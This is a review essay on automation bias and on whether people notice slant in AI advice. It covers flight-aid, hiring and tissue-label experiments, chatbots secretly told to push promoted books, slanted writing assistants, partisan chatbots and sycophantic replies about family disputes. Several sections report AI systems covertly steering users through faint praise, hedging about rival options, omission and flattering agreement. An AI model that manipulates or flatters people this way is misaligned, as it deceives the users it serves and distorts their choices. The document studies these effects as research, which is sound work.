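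A reader of a one-sided chatbot answer may give too much weight to the points it makes, which resembles a commission error, and may never think of the points it leaves out, which resembles an omission error.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and some gauges. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to a hundred events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

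Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of only 0.18 of the same six, so the events were easy to see for anyone who was looking. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

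But people with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. Relying on the aid was reasonable on average. It hurt performance on the few events where a human check would have been useful, and those are the events that matter if the human is there as a safeguard.

### Workload, trust and a good record

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained much of it by attention. People fail to monitor a system mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did for Skitka's students. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

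Trust also matters, but someone can doubt a system in general and still not check it at a particular moment. In Skitka's experiment, students who made more errors of either kind tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and took some responsibility off them. Yet the students as a group underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

People are less likely to check a system that has been reliable. In earlier experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught fewer failures when a system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A chatbot that has answered a hundred ordinary questions well has the kind of record that discourages people from checking its next answer.

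### Errors that all lean one way

Skitka's aid made mistakes that were scattered across different events, whereas bias is systematic. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested advice that was consistently wrong in one way. Participants judged whether images of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells, which determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. Some participants also saw a coloured label above each image, supposedly from an AI, that read "positive" or "negative". The label was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, or the reverse for participants who had learned the opposite colour rule.

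In the second experiment, participants with the labels misjudged 35% of those ten images, compared with 6% for participants without them. After the researchers removed the labels, the first group still misjudged 18% of such images, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned in the AI's direction on images split exactly half and half, which they had never seen with a label. In the third experiment, errors fell only from 37% to 33% after the labels were removed. Another group did the task alone first and misjudged only 7%, but their errors still rose to 37% once the labels appeared.

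Vicente and Matute also asked participants whether they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had seen the labels said yes, so the other 42% could in principle have made all the errors. In the third experiment, 80.7% said yes, which left too few others to account for all the errors. Even if those others had misjudged all ten images, the people who said yes must have misjudged about 22% of them to produce the overall average, three times the error rate of people working alone. Some may have noticed the mistakes only towards the end, but noticing that the system made mistakes didn't stop people from copying them.

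Every group saw some wrong labels, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with these percentages. People could also have noticed a few wrong labels without realising that they all involved the same kind of image.

### The influence of the word "AI"

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The first participants called 53% of the sets sad, although only half were. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The program exaggerated the small human bias because leaning towards the more common answer is a good way to predict noisy data.

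A new group of 50 participants gave an answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer on 32.7% of trials when the program disagreed with them, while another group changed theirs on only 11.3% when a human disagreed. Over time, the program also affected what people answered before they saw its answer. The share of sets they called sad rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the final block.

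Glickman and Sharot then swapped the descriptions. Participants who believed that the program was a person changed their answers on 16.8% of disagreements, while those who believed that a person was an AI changed theirs on 31.8%. Most of the extra deference therefore came from the label "AI" rather than the answers themselves. This resembles the halo effect, except that the influence came from a reputation for competence rather than a pleasant manner.

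Deference of this kind isn't always a mistake. In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from three algorithms in turn. The accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate by about as much as the biased one made them more biased, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If people underestimate the influence of a biased source, asking them about it is a poor way to measure it.

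### Biased advice about job candidates

The faces and dots had no social meaning, and people might be more alert to something as widely discussed as racial bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened CVs. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. A participant who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

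Participants made their first choice without advice. In later rounds, a simulated AI recommended some of the candidates, either evenly across races or with a racial bias. The researchers set the moderate bias by measuring how strongly real language models preferred White candidates. They also tested the same bias in reverse. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
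|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent. When the AI recommended no White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they had been without advice.

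Wilson and colleagues measured what participants did but didn't ask whether they had noticed the bias. The advice was also easy to follow. With four similar candidates and little time, participants could use the recommendation as a tiebreaker without thinking any less of the other candidates. Real recruiters with a strong preference might be harder to sway. Still, a tiebreaker that always favors the same group does harm, because it excludes another group.

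There is some evidence that noticing bias reduces its influence. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, choices changed by only 4% on average when the advice matched the stereotype by favoring White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones. When the advice reversed this pattern, their choices changed by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the AI once they noticed its bias.

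In 2025, a group that included S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State tested more directly whether people notice bias in AI. In three experiments with 769 people, the group showed participants some of the photographs used to train an AI to recognise emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad ones mostly Black. The researchers then asked whether the system treated racial groups equally. Most participants didn't see a problem in the photographs. Black participants were more likely to notice one, particularly when the photographs linked Black people with sadness. Participants in general were more likely to notice bias when they saw the system make more mistakes with one race than another.

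People missed this slant even though there was no advice to follow and no fluent prose to impress them. Much like the points in a one-sided answer, each photograph was unremarkable on its own, and the imbalance was visible only in the collection as a whole.

### Summaries that people ranked below reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested paragraphs of text instead of labels. They showed 278 Americans four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer opinion and four real reviews. The researchers edited each summary into a positive and a negative version that covered the same features, so a camera's autofocus was fast in one and slow in the other. Participants rated the product on five-point scales before and after reading each source.

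The summaries moved ratings of the product by about 0.64 points toward their verdict. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, and both had more effect when people read them before the reviews. Afterwards, participants ranked the product description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had influenced them more than the reviews had in about 28%. Some explained their preference with comments such as "I listen to people over AI."

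Participants' rankings matched the more influential source in about two-thirds of cases. They gave the reviews too much credit in about 28% of cases and the summary too much in about 5%. These results partly support the conclusion that people distrusted the summaries and were moved by them anyway. But ranking a summary below a review doesn't mean distrusting it, and a source can be influential without being the most helpful. Wang and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis and present it as exploratory.

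The reviews could also undo a summary's influence. When the two conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews, even if they had read the summary first. A second source therefore seems to help if people read it, but shopping sites and search engines usually put the AI summary at the top, and many people read no further.

### A baseline for charm

People can follow biased advice without noticing the bias even when the advice has no charm. Hardly any of the advice in these studies had a tone. The flight aid gave short instructions, the tissue labels were one word long, and the hiring system only marked the candidates it preferred. Wang and colleagues' summaries were fluent paragraphs, but the experiment had no clumsily written version to compare them with.

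Any effect of charm therefore has to be measured against that baseline. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, 42% of the people who saw labels reported no mistakes, even though the labels weren't friendly. If a study found that 42% of readers missed the slant in a friendly chatbot's answers, that figure alone wouldn't show that friendliness was the cause. The tasks are too different for the experiment's figure to serve as a general benchmark, so each study needs to include a plain version of its own answers for comparison.

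Charm also can't have a large effect when people already follow biased advice most of the time. When the hiring system recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, participants already chose mostly White candidates 90% of the time, so a charming explanation could have raised that rate by at most ten percentage points. A larger effect would be possible where people catch the bias about half the time.

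Glickman and Sharot's swapped descriptions complicate the question. If people defer to a source partly because they think it is a machine, a chatbot that sounds warm and human might lose some of that deference even as people like it more. Warmth could then leave the chatbot's overall influence unchanged, or even reduce it. Experiments in which the AI has no conversational style can't settle which happens, but they do show that researchers should call the source an AI in both the plain and the charming version.

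The baseline rate at which people notice slant is probably lower than these experiments suggest, because Skitka's students could check gauges and Vicente and Matute's participants could count cells, while readers of a chatbot's answer often have nothing to check it against.

### Awareness as a legal safeguard

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants. Companies must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of this possible tendency. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that Article 14 focuses on awareness and does too little about the causes of over-reliance, such as a system's design and the conditions in which people use it.

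Skitka's second experiment at least partly supports the objection. It used the same flight task with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Telling students they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving them a partner. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced only one kind. They obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. A later paper on inherited bias, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also reports a benefit from warnings.

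But the same teaching had no effect on omissions. A student could resist a wrong instruction just by checking the gauge it referred to, but had to keep watching everything to catch an unannounced event. An overseer reading a one-sided answer likewise has to notice something that nothing has pointed out, and knowing about automation bias doesn't tell them which points are missing.

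## Experiments in which people use a slanted model and are asked whether they noticed

The flight aid, the tissue labels and the hiring system gave advice without any conversation. Chatbots and writing assistants produce whole sentences. Several research teams have deliberately slanted one of these tools and let people use it without telling them about the slant. Most then asked people whether they had noticed. Among people who had not been told, the share who said they had noticed ranged from about 15% to 54%.

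### Steering shoppers towards promoted books

The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the largest to ask chatbot users this question. Its 2,012 participants were American e-book readers, who each chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495. In the chat conditions, the chatbot ran on one of five leading models from the start of 2026, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Each search of the catalogue returned five books, one of them promoted.

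Each of the five conditions had about 400 people. The search page put promoted books at the top of its results. The neutral chatbot also put the promoted book first, but used the catalogue's own descriptions. The persuading chatbot wrote its own descriptions and was told to push the promoted book hard ("Do not be afraid to be explicit"). The labelled chatbot had much the same instructions, but its users were warned beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. The subtle chatbot was told to persuade people without their noticing.

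| Condition | Chose a promoted book | Reported bias or steering | Share of the books they then named that were promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

One book in five was promoted, so people choosing at random would have picked a promoted one 20% of the time. People using the search page did so only slightly more often, and replacing the page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people increased the rate greatly, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they followed that instruction.

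Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the persuading chatbot reported any steering. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured, so most of them had really noticed something.

Every condition promoted some books, so there is no true false alarm rate, but the search page's rate comes close. Its users chose promoted books at nearly the chance rate, and those who reported bias did little better than chance at naming the favoured books, which suggests that most of them were guessing. The neutral chatbot is probably a better substitute, because its users were also talking to a chatbot. Of those users, 10.7% reported bias. Using 10.7% as the false alarm rate gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 for the persuading chatbot and 0.2 for the subtle one. Both figures are rough and may be a little low, since some of the neutral chatbot's users had correctly noticed that it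 listed promoted books first.

The subtle chatbot may have been harder to notice than the persuading chatbot mainly because it pushed less. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it raised the share of people choosing promoted books by 14 points and the share reporting bias by only 4 points, a difference that could be chance. These increases were roughly 40% and 34% as large as the persuading chatbot's. The subtle chatbot's descriptions of promoted books were 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 words longer for the persuading chatbot, and it was much less selective in tying books to the reader's stated tastes. Such differences in the descriptions statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap in influence between the two chatbots.

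People rated the persuading chatbot as highly as the neutral one, at 4.16 on a five-point scale, and rated the search page 3.85. They could swap their chosen book for a dollar, and the persuading chatbot's users kept theirs about as often as everyone else did. When the researchers then told them which books had been promoted, the share keeping their book fell only from 37.6% to 32.4%.

### Faint praise for the other books

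To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the tactics in every book description, after checking the labels against those of two human coders. The persuading chatbot used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for promoted books than for others. It rarely said anything provably false, but it often praised a promoted book's reputation in ways that nobody could check from the catalogue. It added caveats or warnings to its descriptions of the other books 55 points more often than for promoted ones, and it gave the other books flat descriptions with no reason to read them 42 points more often.

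How the chatbot treated the other books predicted people's choices best. Other things being equal, a conversation in which the chatbot hedged about every other book and never about the promoted one was 21 points more likely to end in a promoted choice than one in which it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for linking a book to the reader's tastes. Superlatives had no significant association with choices, but the chatbot used them for nearly every promoted book, so there were few cases without them to compare. The chatbot chose its tactics during each conversation and may have hedged more with shoppers who were already easy to persuade, so these figures do not prove that hedging caused the choices.

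It is easy to see why neglect might work without attracting attention. A flat description of a novel looks like an ordinary description of a dull novel. To tell a dull book from a dull write-up, a shopper would need to see what the chatbot would have written had that book been the promoted one, and a single answer never includes that. Excessive praise is at least there on the screen to arouse suspicion. (The analysis of tactics covers what people chose rather than what they noticed, so nobody has yet confirmed that shoppers overlook neglect more often than praise.)

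The shoppers still had an advantage over the resident who asks about the high street. They saw five descriptions together, so an alert shopper could notice that one was much longer and warmer than the rest. The resident sees one answer about one plan. That answer leaves out neighbours who can't walk far, so the resident has no flat description of them to notice.

### What the labels changed

Labels and an advance warning raised the share of people who reported steering from 22.3% to 39.9%, but reduced the share who chose promoted books only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That drop could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of up to 15 points. The labelled and subtle chatbots also ran about two weeks after the other conditions, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment.

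More surprisingly, 60% of people reported no bias or steering even after reading a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and then seeing the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to how the chatbot was arguing. Consistent with this, when the researchers later explained the whole experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell by 5.0 points in the labelled condition, almost exactly as much as in the condition without labels. The explanation apparently still told people something new. A simpler possibility is that some people don't count openly declared advertising as "bias". If so, the 39.9% who reported bias or steering don't include everyone who knew the chatbot was steering them.

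Either way, the share of users who noticed the promotion rose much more than its influence on their choices fell. A company that measured only whether users noticed the promotion would conclude that its labels were helping, even though more than half of its users still chose the promoted product.

### Slanted writing suggestions

People may find it harder to separate a model's slant from their own opinions when it helps write their argument than when it gives them shopping advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote, according to 500 independent judges, and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards.

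Some of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University as first author, reports the results. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all in favour of testing, and could accept one by pressing tab. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

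On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, although it also supplied the arguments that might reasonably have changed people's minds. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, therefore concluded that new information did not fully explain the influence.

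About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet the shift appeared among them too. The shift might occur because people bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, or because they infer their opinions from it. Both explanations are less convincing for people who refused every suggestion, unless the suggestions indirectly changed what they wrote. The suggestions may also have kept one side's arguments in people's minds. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not show which explanation is right.

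*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers some support for the third. It found that people writing with an AI shift from drawing ideas from memory to judging and developing the ideas the AI suggests. They may check each suggestion carefully and approve it on its merits, but never think of an objection that would have occurred to them if they had written without the AI.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views several weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote unaided did not change.

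### Whether those writers had noticed

Roughly three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Together with the shift in attitudes, these answers look like strong evidence that the slant swayed people without their noticing.

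These findings are a little weaker than they look. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments, and a writer can find a suggestion reasonable while knowing that it takes a side. The suggestions were also completions of sentences in an opinion essay, and few people expect half a sentence to present both sides. When someone had typed "In my view" about the death penalty, for example, the assistant suggested that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestions all favored the same side, but a writer would have had to keep track of them to notice the slant.

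The comparison groups wrote unaided or with a list, so nobody used an even-handed assistant, and the published percentage doesn't show whether writers could detect the slant. If three-quarters of people would also call an even-handed assistant balanced, these writers could not tell the two apart at all, but if 95% would, they could to some extent.

Some of the writers who denied being influenced may have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the writers moved a whole point and the rest did not move.

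The timing of the question is another difficulty. Participants judged the assistant after writing, when their opinions had already moved towards its position. Research on hostile media suggests that people take their own view as roughly the fair one, so a writer whom the assistant had just persuaded would tend to see its suggestions as fairer than before. Being persuaded may therefore make people less likely to notice bias, even without a friendly tone, and this would affect any study that asks about bias only at the end.

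The second experiment also tested whether telling people about the bias would help, by warning some participants before they wrote and explaining the bias to others right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. With 1,097 people spread over four topics and several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. The result matches that of the "Sponsored" labels, although a shopper who sees a label can pick another book, while a writer who hears that an assistant is biased still has to write the essay and still sees its next suggestion.

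### Bias that no single user could see

In some cases, nothing in a user's session reveals the slant. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 university students read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students had no AI help, some had a neutral assistant, and others had one with hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones.

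The researchers used a program to classify each sentence of an essay as "agentic" (describing someone as independent or driven to achieve) or "communal" (describing someone as warm or cooperative). They then compared the share of agentic sentences in essays about men and about women. A positive gap means the share was higher for men.

| Help with the essay | Gap between essays about men and about women |
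|---|---|
| None | 0.117 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.032 |
| Biased assistant | 0.242 |

When the biased model wrote whole essays alone, the gap was 0.343, so most of its bias remained even when students used their own judgment. Nearly all of this bias came from playing down women's ambition, while the essays about men hardly changed. Like the chatbot that played down rival books, the assistant biased the essays mainly by leaving things out.

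Each student wrote about one person. A student who read that a young woman was caring and good with people had no way of knowing that a man with the same record would have come across as a leader. Nothing in the essay had to be false or unusual. The bias only appears when someone compares the two sets of essays, as the researchers did. They measured what students wrote rather than what they noticed, but even a very suspicious student probably couldn't have been sure of bias from one essay.

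The result for the neutral assistant suggests that models can also reduce bias. Students working alone described men as significantly more agentic than women, whereas those with the neutral assistant showed no significant gap. The estimates of these gaps are imprecise because each condition had only about 20 essays about each sex.

*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to openly stated bias. In the study, 122 Spanish speakers used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with generalisations about men and women from Google's autocomplete function, such as "Men suppress their feelings", mixed with well-established statements, such as that women hold fewer positions of power. The typical rating was 3 for the autocomplete statements and 4 for the others. Telling people that some of the statements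 came from an AI had no significant effect on agreement.

The ratings measured agreement, not whether people noticed bias, so participants may have rated the autocomplete statements lower because they thought them false. Still, they were somewhat wary of sweeping claims, even without a warning. Hossain's students had no sweeping claim to object to, only a description that fitted the person in front of them.

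### Partisan chatbots

One of these experiments did include a neutral model and asked its users the same question. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each person talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now an old and fairly weak model. To slant the model, the researchers gave it hidden instructions to answer as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican" without using words that would give this away.

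Participants did two tasks. In one, they learned about little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), and said before and after whether they supported each one. In the other, they played a mayor dividing spare money between schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They sent the chatbot a draft budget, discussed it and then submitted a final one.

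People moved towards the model's side, often away from their own party's. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut the share for schools by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for schools by 5.0. Some of the movement on the little-known topics was not significant, partly because the neutral model had also made both parties more favourable to the liberal positions, leaving little room for the liberal model to move them further.

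The slant was again mostly in the emphasis. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but framed the budget differently. The conservative one kept returning to security and the liberal one to fairness. In one conversation about zoning for blocks of flats, a Republican thought it would help people who can't afford to buy. The conservative model replied that it could help, but that some people worry about crowding, traffic and property values. When the participant suggested that location and rent would matter, the model gave more of the opponents' objections. The participant thanked it for raising points they hadn't considered and decided against the zoning. Each reply was moderate in tone and presented the objections as other people's.

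At the end, participants said whether they felt the models "were biased in any way", choosing between definitely or likely yes and definitely or likely no. About 54% of those with a slanted model said yes, and the share was the same for both parties. Fisher and colleagues do not state a false alarm rate, but it can be calculated from their tables. Of the 195 participants who gave the right answer for the model they had used, 101 had a slanted model and 94 had the neutral one. Since 111 people used the neutral model, the remaining 17, or about 15%, wrongly called it biased.

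The detection rate of 54% and false alarm rate of 15% give a d′ of about 1.1, about twice the rough estimate for the persuading chatbot in the bookshop. These people could tell slanted models from a neutral one moderately well. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, given how the neutral model moved opinions. But the question didn't ask which way the model leaned, so some people who said yes may have had another kind of bias in mind.

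### Whether noticing protected them

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the biased model influenced people who noticed the bias and people who didn't. This suggests that even successful oversight would change little, but the evidence is weak.

People were randomly assigned to a model, but whether they noticed its bias depended on how the conversation went. Someone whose chatbot pushed especially hard would be more likely to notice the bias and might also be moved more. Noticing could therefore protect people quite well even if those who noticed appeared as influenced as those who didn't. Being persuaded could also make the model seem fair, which would make noticing look more protective than it is. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't establish cause and may have had too few people.

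The groups are small. Among the Democrats who used a slanted model, 51 noticed the slant and about 43 did not, and each of these groups was split between a liberal and a conservative model.

The statistical method makes a protective effect even harder to find. The researchers scored movement to the right as positive and movement to the left as negative, then added a single term for noticing that covered both slanted models. If noticing halved each model's influence, people who noticed the conservative model's bias would end up further left than those who didn't, while people who noticed the liberal model's bias would end up further right. The single term averages these two effects, so they largely cancel out and noticing appears to have no effect.

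Opposing effects should cancel less on the topics that liberals usually support, because only the conservative model had a clear effect there. Among Democrats, that model's effect was 1.52 on the regression's scale. The term for noticing was −0.31, the direction expected if noticing reduces the influence. But the margin of error runs from about −1.0 to 0.4, so noticing might have removed a substantial part of the influence or none of it.

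The paper's more hopeful finding, that people who say they know more about AI are less affected, has the same weakness. It rests mainly on a term of −0.79 for Democrats on topics that conservatives support. That term means that Democrats who said they knew more about AI moved further left on average than other Democrats, whichever model they used. It doesn't measure whether they were harder to influence.

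The labels and warnings are better evidence on this point, because the writing experiment assigned warnings at random, and who saw a label did not depend on the conversation. They suggest that telling people about a slant does little to reduce its influence. They don't show what happens when people notice a slant on their own, which may take closer reading and produce stronger doubts.

### Why other readers did see slant

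In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, by contrast, Americans did perceive slant. They made 180,126 paired comparisons of answers to political questions, and both Democrats and Republicans saw the models as leaning left. Democrats therefore reported a slant towards their own side, which research on hostile media suggests is the hardest kind to see. The answers came from models that people actually use, with no hidden instruction to be radical.

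The pairing may explain much of the difference, because a second answer can supply what the first left out. If one answer about the high street mentions people who can't walk far, even a reader who had never thought of them can notice that the other answer omits them. Readers choosing between two answers also don't have to decide how much suspicion is enough to report a slant. In signal detection theory, a reader with a d′ of 0.5 will correctly pick the slanted answer from a pair about 64% of the time. The same reader, seeing a single slanted answer and having a high threshold for reporting a slant, might report one only 22% of the time, as the persuading chatbot's users did.

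The survey also collected about 6,000 comparisons for each of its 30 questions, so averaging them can reveal a lean that most individuals would miss. If 55% of the judgments on a question favoured one direction, that split would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even though 45% went the other way. The survey can therefore show that the public as a whole perceives a slant in the models without showing that a typical user would notice it in a typical answer.

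The studies also differ in when people were asked the question. All the experiments that measured noticing asked about it only after people had finished shopping, writing or planning a budget. Westwood's respondents read the answers in order to judge them, which probably makes bias easier to notice. In the bookshop experiment, an advance warning and labels together nearly doubled the share of people who reported steering, but the labels also identified the promoted books, so the warning alone may have had a smaller effect.

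Familiar topics seem the least likely explanation. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics and still found the highest rate of noticing among the experiments with a hidden slant, although the budget task, which involved more familiar issues, may have raised it. The death penalty is a very familiar controversy, yet most of the people who wrote about topics like that one with a slanted assistant found the assistant balanced. Familiarity could still help, because people can supply a missing argument only if they know it, and Westwood's respondents were judging answers about politics, where many would know what each side says.

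Reputation could also explain the survey's results, because respondents who had heard that chatbots lean left could have said so without detecting much slant in the answers. The survey can't rule this out, since it had no independent measure of slant. A better test would give some readers one answer and others a pair, include answers that independent judges had found balanced, and tell only half the readers in advance what to look for.

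### No experiment varied charm

None of these studies gave one group a warm version of a slanted answer and another group a cold version with the same content, so they can't show whether charm keeps people from noticing the slant. Fisher and colleagues told all three versions of their budget adviser to be conversational, which kept the style similar, so they didn't test its effect.

The bookshop experiment comes closest to testing whether charm hides bias, though it wasn't designed to. People enjoyed the neutral chatbot more than the search page but were about as likely to report bias (10.7% compared with 11.7%). This is mildly reassuring, but both only put promoted books first, which left so little bias to notice that even a strong effect of charm would have been hard to detect.

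Both of the chatbots that hid their purpose promoted certain books, but the persuading one gushed more about them and said more about how well they suited the reader. People noticed it more often than the subtle one, which hints that enthusiasm did not work as a disguise. But the chatbot gushed only about promoted books, so its enthusiasm was part of the slant and a clue to it. A chatbot that was equally warm about all five books might have hidden its preference better, or might have lost most of its power to steer people.

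## Experiments that vary tone and agreement separately

To separate the effect of a chatbot's tone from that of its slant, researchers have to write an answer for each side, each in two tones. Cheng and colleagues did this with advice about family quarrels in an experiment with 804 people (study 2a). The version of their paper that *Science* published in March 2026 includes this experiment and two others, with 2,405 American participants in total.

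### One reply in four versions

The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose four cases in which the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, but the language model GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells his parents, and then his siblings, that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and cries for the rest of Christmas.

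The researchers used GPT-4o's own reply as the agreeing version. To get a disagreeing version, they had the model rewrite that reply to follow the forum's argument. They then had it rewrite both as a close friend might put them. The neutral agreeing reply opens with "You're not in the wrong" and calls the man thoughtful. The warm agreeing reply opens with "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong" and makes much the same points.

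Each participant imagined being the poster, read one of the four replies and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated their own behaviour and the AI, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an agreeing reply than after a disagreeing one, calculated from the regression results in Cheng and colleagues' preprint.

| What people rated | Effect of agreement, neutral tone | Effect of agreement, warm tone |
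|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | −0.02 |

Agreeing replies made people feel about two points more in the right, regardless of tone. In the messages they wrote, three-quarters of the people who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an agreeing one.

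Tone had no significant effect on these judgments. When the reply disagreed, a warm tone raised people's sense of being in the right by 0.15 points, with a margin of error from −0.16 to 0.47. A warm tone might have had some effect, but it was probably at most about a quarter as large as the effect of agreement. The range would have been much wider if the experiment had been too small to detect anything.

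The rewriting changed a little more than the tone. The neutral disagreeing reply calls the man's actions poorly thought out and suggests that such insensitivity may be why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The warm version says the announcement "might have felt a bit insensitive" and that the man probably meant no harm. This criticism is milder as well as friendlier, so it should have left people feeling more in the right. It made no significant difference, which strengthens the case that tone had little effect here.

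A more serious limit of the comparison is that no group read an even-handed reply. The two-point gap could come from agreeing replies that reassured people, disagreeing replies that shamed them, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. That is also a finding about noticing, since it suggests that people asking for advice expect to be told if they have done something wrong.

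In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, but both to stay polite, respectful and empathic. With tone roughly constant, agreement still raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.03 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49. These effects are smaller than in study 2a, perhaps because people know more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's.

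### Warm agreement can look insincere

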